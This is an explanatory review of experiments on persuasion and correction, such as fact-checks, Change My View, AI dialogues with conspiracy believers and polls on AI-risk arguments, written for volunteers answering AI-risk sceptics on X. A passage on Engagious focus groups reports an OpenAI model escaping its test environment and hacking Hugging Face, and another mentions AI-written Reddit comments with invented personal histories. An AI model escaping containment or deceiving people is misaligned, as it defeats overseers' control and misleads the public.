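Other studies give a similar range. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested corrections in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, they contacted participants in three of those countries again and still detected an effect on 11 of 17 issues, with about 40 percent of the original effect remaining. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, with 6,983 participants in two experiments, found that most of the effect disappeared within two weeks, although reminders made it last longer. The wording of a correction may also matter. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, the corrections that lasted longest showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people better remembered that there had been a correction.

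These participants mostly read a full fact-check because a survey showed it to them. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* tested short corrections by other users, which are closer to a post on X, with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The corrections lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, often too little to be statistically significant, and adding a link to a fact-check made no significant difference.

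### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that everyone who receives persuasive information updates their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data* gives his example of evidence that free school lunches reduce dropout rates. Both supporters and opponents of the policy view it more favorably after seeing the evidence, but the two groups still disagree.

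Some of the support comes from opinion writing, which is closer to an argument about AI risk than a fact-check is. *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* tested five op-eds on a sample of the public and a sample of elites. The op-eds moved views on the policy they discussed by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts. This change in attitude is large and lasting compared with the effects of the fact-checks, probably because an op-ed makes a whole case for a policy, whereas a fact-check removes one false claim. A volunteer who wants to change someone's view of AI risk may therefore do better to make the positive case at length than to correct an error, although few experiments have tested AI-risk arguments directly.

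Messages do not always move both parties in parallel. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) compared types of message, including some about Covid booster shots, and found that information and guidance did so when they had any effect. Endorsements were less predictable. Some divided people according to how they felt about the endorser, some backfired with all groups, and some had no effect. Someone who answers an accelerationist by listing the famous scientists who worry about AI is relying on endorsements, and may lose the readers who dislike those scientists.

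To illustrate Coppock's finding, suppose a well-known critic is 95 percent sure that warnings about AI catastrophe are nonsense, and an undecided reader is 55 percent sure. A good argument lowers both figures by six points. The undecided reader is now at 49 percent, just below the midpoint, while the critic is at 89 percent and will post the same things as before.

Repeating the argument doesn't help as much as one might hope. If the critic reads an equally good argument every week, and half of the accumulated effect fades between one week and the next, the total effect can never exceed

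6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 points.

That leaves the critic at 83. The calculation assumes that later arguments work as well as the first and that their effects add up, and both assumptions probably overstate the total effect. The maximum effect would be larger if each argument's effect lasted longer or if arguments came more often.

In *Conversation among critics*, a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Diana Mutz asked how groups can ever agree if their views always move in parallel. They can if one side sees more of the evidence than the other, or has already moved as far as it can. Neither is likely on X, where the feed shows each person more of what they already engage with.

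Survey participants also differ from public advocates. A strong Republican in a survey answers privately and loses nothing by shifting a few points. Someone with 50,000 followers and two years of posts mocking AI safety would have to explain a change of mind to those followers. Coppock's result is probably some evidence of what such a person privately thinks after reading a good argument, but very weak evidence of what they will say next. So a hostile answer from a committed opponent isn't evidence that the argument had no effect, and a volunteer who judges their work by whether opponents concede will almost always conclude it failed.

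### Correcting people in public

One experiment tested corrections on Twitter, now X. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, began with 2,000 users of mixed political views who had each shared one of 11 false news articles. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the researchers set up automated accounts that looked human, were at least three months old and had at least 1,000 followers. These accounts replied publicly to the users, politely saying that the article might not be true and linking to a page on the fact-checking site Snopes that showed it was false.

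Over the following 24 hours, the corrected users reposted news from sources that were about 1 percent less accurate. Their reposts were also a little over 1 percent more partisan, and the language in them was about 3 percent more toxic. The posts they wrote themselves didn't get worse. Partisan hostility wasn't the obvious cause, since the effects were slightly larger when the correcting account appeared to share the user's party.

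David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks the cause was attention. People put some thought into their own posts but repost quickly, so whatever is on their mind influences their reposts more. He had expected a correction to make people think about accuracy. Being corrected in public seems instead to have made them think about social matters such as embarrassment.

This is compatible with the surveys because the two kinds of study measured different things. The surveys measured whether people still believed the corrected claim, while Mosleh and colleagues tracked what people reposted afterwards, mostly on other subjects. A user could have read the Snopes page, accepted it, and still reposted worse material because they were annoyed. Survey participants are also mostly bystanders to the claims they see, whereas every user in the Twitter experiment had shared a false claim and was corrected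 in public.

The effects were small, and the study's unusual setting may have influenced them. The replies came around 81 days after the original posts, according to notes on the study in 1Cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. Most people would find it strange for an unknown account to bring up something they shared nearly three months earlier. A volunteer who replies within the hour and answers the particular argument, instead of sending a stock message, might get a better or worse reaction. Community notes don't seem to do general harm of this kind. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) found no overall change in corrected users' later original posts.

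Still, this is the closest anyone has come to testing what the 2024 proposal asked volunteers to do, and the result was slightly negative for the people being corrected. The case for replying therefore has to rest mainly on how it affects onlookers. Rand suggested that people could post about the importance of accuracy without attacking a specific post. Similarly, a volunteer can answer an argument in their own post without naming anyone.

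### Conspiracy believers and a language model

The most encouraging evidence about committed believers comes from conversations with an AI model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory in their own words, gave the evidence they found convincing, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their answers and instructed to talk them out of the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

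Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, or roughly 17 points on the scale. About a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint, but most participants still leaned toward their theory. The effect had not shrunk when the researchers contacted participants again two months later. It also appeared among people who said the theory was important to how they saw themselves, the closest group to committed readers in this research.

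Overlapping teams later replicated the result and looked for its cause. In one experiment, the effect largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts or evidence, so politeness and patience alone can't explain it. In another, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that a knowledgeable person might get similar results. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations reduced belief in the false claims discussed but didn't make people any better at spotting new ones.

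A reply on X lacks advantages that these conversations had. The model could write hundreds of words in each turn, enough to set out the evidence and explain it. It also answered the reasons the person had given. Someone may believe the off-switch argument because they picture AI as a single machine in a data centre, or because they trust companies to act in time, and answering the first reason doesn't address the second. Most corrections can't adapt like this because they are one message written for everybody.

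The conversations were also private, so participants could concede a point without losing face, and they had agreed in advance to take part. The experiments didn't compare private with public versions, so nobody knows how much of the effect depends on privacy. But the contrast with Mosleh and colleagues' findings fits Rand's suggestion that embarrassment matters. It gives a volunteer some reason to move a promising exchange into direct messages, although onlookers won't see what is said there.

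These dialogues persuaded people with facts, which may limit how well the method carries over to AI risk. A well-informed model can document the errors of someone who thinks the moon landings were staged, but a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent may have every documented fact right.

### Change My View

On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change their mind. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award it a mark called a delta and explain why. Unlike a survey, the forum shows ordinary people trying to persuade strangers in public and sometimes succeeding.

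*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than two years of these discussions. People who replied early were more likely to earn a delta. A few rounds of back-and-forth improved the odds, but after about five rounds the challenger had almost no chance. Successful replies tended to be longer and to use different words from the original post, the latter perhaps meaning they raised considerations the poster had missed. These are all correlations, and early replies may do better simply because they make the obvious points first.

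AI models seem to do well there too. In 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments for months, some with invented personal histories. The researchers reported in a draft that these comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. They dropped plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent.

People who post on the forum Change My View ask for counterarguments, and the forum's customs reward them for admitting a change of mind. Even so, many keep their original view. An accelerationist who posts on X has not asked for counterarguments, and their followers are more likely to punish a concession than to reward it. The forum's success rates are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on what volunteers can expect on X.

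The timing result is more useful in practice. If five rounds is about the limit among people who want to be persuaded, there is little reason to go further with someone who doesn't. A volunteer could reasonably write one careful reply, answer a sincere question or two, and stop when the other person begins repeating themselves. Questions such as "what would you expect to see if you were wrong?" can help show early whether the other person wants to be persuaded.

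## What arguments about AI risk have done in experiments

Many studies testing arguments about AI risk are small, and some have no comparison group. A short text about catastrophe usually raises readers' concern slightly on average, while most individual answers stay the same. These studies measure whether people became more worried, not whether they became better informed.

### Headlines about catastrophe

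The largest test is also the closest to a social media feed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias, or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but hardly in style.

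Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, people who had read the catastrophe headlines gave higher ratings than the group that read nothing, by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the difference was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. These differences are 3 to 7 percent of the scale's length. Part of the effect may be that people who had just read about catastrophe were still thinking about it.

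Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. They found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated present harms as slightly less serious, but the result narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and a larger follow-up found no such effect. Participants rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. A volunteer who meets the distraction argument on X can therefore cite a randomised experiment against it. However, the experiment covers only the opinions of individual readers, and some people who make the argument are talking about how newspapers and governments divide their attention.

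### One argument at a time

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a rougher 2024 survey by AI Impacts, covers four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants gave their p(doom), a numerical estimate of the risk, then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again. The average initial estimate was 24 percent, and the median was 11 percent.

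In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer twice. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which could be the net result of larger changes in both directions. For example, if 20 people in 100 raised their estimates by 14 points and 15 lowered theirs by 10, the average would rise by (280 − 150) / 100 = 1.3 points.

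Much of this movement may be noise. About 100 people gave a higher answer the second time and 75 gave a lower one. If both directions were equally likely, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. Answers given with a slider also moved more in both directions than answers given by typing a number or pressing a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

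AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third from last at raising p(doom), ahead of two genuine arguments, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have rated it highly because it makes a good case about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their p(doom) from 26 percent to zero. So a volunteer who gets "great argument" in the replies can't assume that anyone has become more worried.

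### When the counterarguments are visible

The earliest version of the survey listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 people who saw it, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 80, so the evidence of a fall here is stronger than the evidence of a rise among the 500 people in the main poll. The comparison between versions is weaker, because AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from one poll to the next instead of assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

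If the effect is real, it matters a great deal on X, where anyone can reply to a post with a counterargument. A volunteer's own post about AI risk would then often do worse than the same text in a survey. But when a volunteer replies to an accelerationist, the volunteer supplies the counterargument, so the effect might help the volunteer. This is a guess, because AI Impacts didn't test arguments that AI is safe.

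A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested following each counterargument with a response, hoping this would cancel the effect of merely presenting the counterargument. Something similar happened at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where the speaker answered objections from a moderator and the audience's concern rose. The two audiences were very different, but the contrast gives volunteers some reason to go back to their own posts and answer serious objections there.

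### Studies with no comparison group

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reported much larger effects. Wilson assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether it had affected their concern. The task took three minutes on average. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, and Wilson concluded that public concern is easy to influence.

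The design can't support that conclusion. Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand and had no comparison group that read an unrelated text. People who have just read a warning may say it affected them because they think that answer is expected, and friends of the researcher have an extra reason to do so. The answer scale also had three options for degrees of "more concerned" but only one for "less concerned" and one for "no change". If all 100 people had picked at random, about 60 would have reported more concern.

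Wilson also misread a statistic. An analysis of the four texts gave an effect size of 0.228, which Wilson took to mean that the material had a moderate effect on concern. That statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not whether reading any of them changed people's minds. The differences weren't statistically significant.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a better study with a similar gap. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks" and "makes decisions", changes readers' views. Across four groups totalling 718 people, this wording made little or no difference. A volunteer who removes such verbs from a post is therefore unlikely to change how readers respond to the argument.

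To check that their method could detect a change in views, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from three alarming articles, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and lost some confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The results were inconclusive about whether the excerpts changed their views on humans losing control of AI.

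Hou and colleagues measured these changes only by comparing readers' answers before and after reading. The two surveys used different questions about safety testing and loss of control, so some of the measured change on those topics may come from the questions themselves. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more trustworthy. It was also by far the strongest result, but a person can think worse of AI's effect on society without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

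### Warnings from experts

The argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments in AI Impacts' survey, although people who worry about AI risk often use it in public. Several commenters suggested that this was because of the number it gave. The text said that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, and most participants had started above 5 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent and learns that experts say 5 percent has good reason to lower their estimate.

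If the commenters are right, the argument did influence people, whose estimates started above the experts' figure and moved down toward it. The same sentence might raise the estimate of an accelerationist who starts near zero. Wilson's text about expert concern also used a 5 percent figure, and it produced the second-largest reported increase in concern of the four texts. Wilson asked readers how concerned they were, not for a probability, so they had no number to adjust. This result fits the commenters' explanation, but the design is too weak to confirm it.

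Warnings from the people who build AI have had mixed results as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial to show approval or disapproval moment by moment as they listen to a script. In July, they heard that people should take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

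Before the August round, details emerged about how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in its script with an account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the danger had sounded like conjecture in July but now seemed real, and the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

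This is useful evidence about what makes the risk plausible, but it is hard to weigh. Engagious' summary includes neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. The August script also acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. These changes may have contributed to the better reception, so it is unclear from the summary how much of it came from the incident alone.

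### Newcomers and experts

The Harvard event provides the clearest evidence about whose views change. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed both polls (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

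Each person chose one of seven ranges for their p(doom), assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The rise was largest among people who had known little about the subject.

| Knowledge before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
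|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four-point fall in the ten experts' average comes from two people, who must have dropped about 20 points each. That is one step between ranges in the middle of the scale. Kestin and Soares call this result tentative.

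The audience was also self-selected. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title may be unusually willing to be convinced. Their median estimate before the talk was already in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the rise.

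There was no comparison group, so some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask about prior knowledge. Someone whose view had just changed a lot might conclude that they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

Soares was measuring the success of his own talk, which Kestin had moderated, so both had an interest in a positive result. They did report that the experts' views moved unfavourably, and they listed most of these weaknesses. Anonymous polling also leaves less room for influence than interviews would. Still, an independent team comparing this talk with one on another subject would provide much better evidence.

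AI experts barely changed their views about AI in a randomised study. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three of these were a passage by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who argues that advanced AI could be dangerous, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future, and an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor AI as capable as humans.

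Experts rated Russell's passage the most convincing, and concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The study was too small to rule one out, since 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Groups that small give a good chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect that Chan and Albarracín reported for corrections about science.

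Some of the written comments show why the passages failed. Several experts objected to forecasts that extrapolate from a trend, and one complained of "dramatic narrativization". A volunteer arguing with machine-learning researchers can expect the same objection to any post based on a rising graph.

### Does learning the concepts raise concern?

Field's study is better known for finding that the less familiar experts were with instrumental convergence, the more they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. About 63 percent of the experts knew little or nothing about it. Familiarity with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, showed a similar correlation. Among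 experts who knew that concept well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If so, explaining safety ideas on X would be a promising use of a volunteer's time. But the correlation between knowing these ideas and worrying about AI could also arise because people who already worry have more reason to read about safety and pick up its vocabulary.

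Choice of career could also produce the correlation between knowledge and concern. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of respondents, and Field recruited most of them from an AI safety fellowship. They know the terms because of their work, and they presumably chose that work because they were concerned. Their average agreement with the off-switch statement was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for academics. A small group that is extreme on both measures can create a correlation across a whole sample, even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among everyone else.

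Experts who knew the concepts and found them unconvincing may also have ignored the survey, since only about one in ten of those invited took part. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

To find out whether teaching raises concern, a researcher would have to explain instrumental convergence to a random half of a group of experts, explain something unrelated to the rest, and compare how concerned the two halves are. Field's passages come closest to this but weren't lessons in the concepts, so their lack of effect doesn't show whether teaching would raise concern.

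Most of Field's experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety, but they worked with AI and had probably formed opinions about it. The newcomers in the Harvard audience, as Kestin and Soares define them, had heard little about the subject. So people with few settled views are probably the most likely to change their minds, and that may not include a machine-learning engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence.

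### Which dangers people respond to

Messages about extinction ranked last among six themes of concern about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each theme had three messages, and the themes were children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest.

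This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed a belief. A person who finds all four messages alarming must still call one the least compelling. Extinction could rank last here and still raise concern among people who read only about that risk, as it did in Hoes and Gilardi's study. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the whole score for mental health, and a poorly written message could have lowered the score for extinction in the same way.

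Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, wanted to know what would lead the public to sign petitions or contact politicians. A volunteer answering someone who has already raised extinction has a different task, and changing the subject to jobs would leave the argument unanswered. The result is more relevant to someone choosing a topic for their own post. Extinction did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident, and Engagious' August groups suggest that the theme may now be easier to make concrete.

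The kind of catastrophe an argument describes seems to matter. In AI Impacts' survey, the arguments that raised p(doom) most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or change coming too fast. Arguments that AI could become a rival species or a competitor with its own goals came next. The survey divided 500 people among eleven arguments, or about 45 for each, so the exact order is unreliable.

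Stories about individuals may help a little. In a study reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and versions about a single victim raised it slightly more than versions with statistics. The technique is better suited to posts about present or smaller harms, because extinction has no individual victim to describe yet.

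Claims that a danger is close can fail to alarm people. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports on a randomised experiment from March 2024 in which people read that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no date. Only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable. UC Merced quotes Anil Menon, one of the researchers, calling Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". An early date may be more credible now, because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the experiment still gives reason not to assume that the most urgent version of a claim is the most persuasive.

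### What people do with a new belief

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, a 2026 experiment with 993 parents, tested whether a new worry about AI changes what people want. Some parents received information about the risk that unrestricted AI tools weaken children's mathematical skills over time. They came to believe that the tools do harm, while the control group still thought they help. The gap between the groups was 0.43 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of this research.

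The parents who now believed in the harm wanted AI tools for their own children as much as before, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everybody. These views can be consistent, since a parent may fear that their child will fall behind if other children keep using the tools. AI companies say something similar about their competitors. For a volunteer who hopes to build support for regulation, this result is more encouraging than the finding that fact-checks rarely change political attitudes, although a risk to schoolwork is much easier to believe in than a risk of extinction.

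People may not need to be persuaded about catastrophic risks to support AI safety policies. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about such risks.

### How far these studies are from a post on X

None of these studies put an argument about AI risk into a live social media feed and measured what readers thought afterwards. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with those closest to that design.

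| Study | What people read or heard | Main difference from reading a post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with opening lines | All five pointed the same way, with no replies beneath |
| AI Impacts | One argument | People stated a p(doom) just before reading and again just after |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages, four at a time | People compared messages and never rated their own concern |
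| Wilson | One text, within a three-minute task | The question asked directly whether the text had worked |
| Field | A passage taking under five minutes | Readers were experts who had agreed to a survey on AI safety |
| Engagious | A scripted case for regulation | People listened to a full argument in a focus group |
| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from three articles | People had to pass comprehension tests |
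| Kestin and Soares | About an hour of talk and discussion | People chose to come and heard the speaker in person |

The most important difference is that people in a study usually read the text they are given, while people who see a post may not. If 40 percent of the people who see a post read it, as in the earlier worked example, an average rise of 1.3 points among readers becomes about half a point among everyone who saw it (0.4 × 1.3 ≈ 0.5).

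Survey texts also have no visible author. On X, readers see a name, a follower count and often a political allegiance before they read the argument, and they can see other people mocking it. These cues could strengthen or weaken a post's effect, but none of the studies in the table varied them.

Over time, the effects could be smaller or larger than these experiments found. AI Impacts, Field, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured views once, straight after people had read or listened. If the effects of arguments about AI risk fade as quickly as those of fact-checks, little of the change would remain after a few weeks. But people on X may see the same argument dozens of times in a year, from several authors, and a single-session experiment can't measure the effect of that repetition.

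## Writing a reply for the people who are watching

People who post bad arguments seldom concede in public and often don't answer at all. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites an observational study in which 73 percent of corrections on Twitter drew no response. Onlookers are a more promising audience because they usually outnumber the poster, most have never defended the argument, and they can change their minds without telling anyone. The case for public replies therefore depends on what people learn from reading a correction addressed to someone else. The experiments that test this directly are about health and science rather than AI.

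### What onlookers take from a correction

The communication researchers Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga call this effect observed correction. In *Observed Correction* (2025), they argue that people understand a topic better after they see one user publicly correct another. Much of their evidence comes from simulated feeds. In an early experiment, reported in *See Something, Say Something* (2018), they showed people a mock Facebook feed with false information about the Zika virus, followed by corrections from either an algorithm or other users. Corrections from other users reduced belief in the false claim.

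*Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Vraga and Bode, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from a mock Twitter feed. A single correction from an unknown user didn't reduce false beliefs about Zika, but one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, 1,384 people took part and every correction contained the same information, so the difference came from who posted it. Volunteers on X are usually unknown to readers, and AI safety has no institution with the CDC's standing.

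Two unknown users did better in a later experiment. In *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode showed 682 students a mock Facebook feed in which somebody shared a surprising health story. Two people replied with links to fact-checks, calling the story completely true in some versions of the feed and completely false in others. When they called it false, students believed the story less and were less inclined to act on it.

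However, the replies worked about as well when they were wrong. Half the students saw a false story (fluoride in drinking water lowers intelligence) and half saw a true one (a tick bite can cause an allergy to red meat), and the replies reduced belief in both by similar amounts. Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues found the same pattern among 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany (*Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, 2024). Onlookers apparently notice that someone disputes a post but often can't tell who is right. A volunteer therefore needs to check their own claim as carefully as the one they are answering.

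In Stoeckel and colleagues' experiments, most versions of the correction lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts by only 0.10 to 0.16 points, or between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. Short user corrections had similarly weak effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom.

### Answering a denier or saying nothing

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) tested what happens when nobody answers, using six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. A speaker argued against a vaccine for an invented disease in five experiments and against action on climate change in the other. Some participants then got no answer, while others heard or read one that corrected the facts, exposed the speaker's technique, or did both.

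For example, the speaker said that nobody should have to take a vaccine that isn't 100 percent safe. An advocate correcting the facts described the vaccine's good safety record. An advocate exposing the technique called this an "impossible expectation", since no medical product, including aspirin, is completely safe.

Leaving the speaker unanswered had the worst effect on the audience. Both kinds of answer helped, and Schmid and Betsch found no clear gain from combining them. They also found no sign that answering backfired, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, who seemed to benefit most. But an answer usually repaired only part of the damage, and in five of the six experiments the audience still ended up less favourable to vaccination or climate action than before the speaker began.

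Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, moved the test to a fictional social media site. Across four experiments, 3,226 Americans read either a thread in which a science denier and an advocate for science each commented twice, or one in which nobody answered the denier. The advocate explained what was misleading about the denier's comments and gave the facts.

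| Comparison | Effect on attitude | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Schmid and Betsch: any answer against none | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Schmid and Betsch: correcting the facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Schmid and Betsch: exposing the technique | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Schmid and Werner: neutral replies against none | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and intention means willingness to get vaccinated, act on climate change or buy genetically modified food. The figures for each technique alone are lower partly because some people in each comparison group heard the other kind of answer. On a 100-point scale, neutral replies improved attitudes by about 7 points in Schmid and Werner's third experiment, on the invented vaccine, and by about 10 in the fourth, on genetically modified food. The fourth result is useful because many people already have opinions about such food, which they can't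 have about an invented disease.

In one recent trial, critical comments on an anti-science video made no difference to viewers' attitudes toward science. Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. Four groups watched an influencer claim that science is built on lies. Three of these also saw critical comments, which were factual, insulting or mixed, and the fourth saw none. Participants tended to find the factual comments most informative and trustworthy. Most were already strongly pro-science and the video had barely changed their attitudes, so the comments had little effect to reverse.

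Length may explain why Schmid and colleagues found larger effects than Stoeckel and colleagues. Schmid's advocates gave reasons in full paragraphs, while one comment in the British experiment was "Well, this is a blatant lie". Till and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which detailed corrections worked better than labelling a claim false. A volunteer's 280-character reply will probably have an effect closer to the smaller ones.

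None of these experiments measured whether the effect on onlookers lasts. Schmid and Betsch also define an advocate for science as someone who defends the scientific consensus, but scientists don't agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Their results probably apply best to false claims about AI and weak inferences, and least to disputes about that likelihood.

### A procedure for replying

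**A reply is worth posting when enough people have already seen the claim**, because it also spreads the post it answers. Suppose a bad argument moves each reader five points in the wrong direction and a good reply moves them four points back. Someone who had already read the argument gains four points from the reply, but a follower who sees both for the first time ends up one point worse off. If the reply reaches 240 existing readers and 100 new ones, the net gain is 240 × 4 − 100 = 860 points. Under an obscure post with 10 existing readers and the same 100 new ones, the net loss is 100 − 10 × 4 = 60 points.

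The numbers are invented, and no experiment has established a minimum audience. Researchers also disagree about whether answering a bad claim gives it legitimacy it doesn't deserve. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* cites one team that argues users who confront anti-vaccine bots only legitimise the "debate", and another that thinks ordinary users can help stop misinformation.

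The case for **stating the true claim first** rests mostly on practitioners' advice. Repeating a false claim isn't always harmful, since the longest-lasting headline corrections did so. *Correcting misinformation by health organizations during measles outbreaks* describes an older worry that people shown a list of "myths" would remember the myths. A better reason to lead with the true claim is that people read carelessly. Only about 41 percent of the students in *Correcting What’s True* could say, moments later, which side the replies had taken. A reply also appears beneath the bad argument, so repeating the argument wastes space.

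Schmid and Betsch's results support **naming the error**. They also suggest that a volunteer can either correct the facts or explain the faulty reasoning, whichever the volunteer does better. The main reason to keep to one error is limited space. *Do the right thing*, an experiment with 610 people, suggests that a reply can also correct a second, related misperception.

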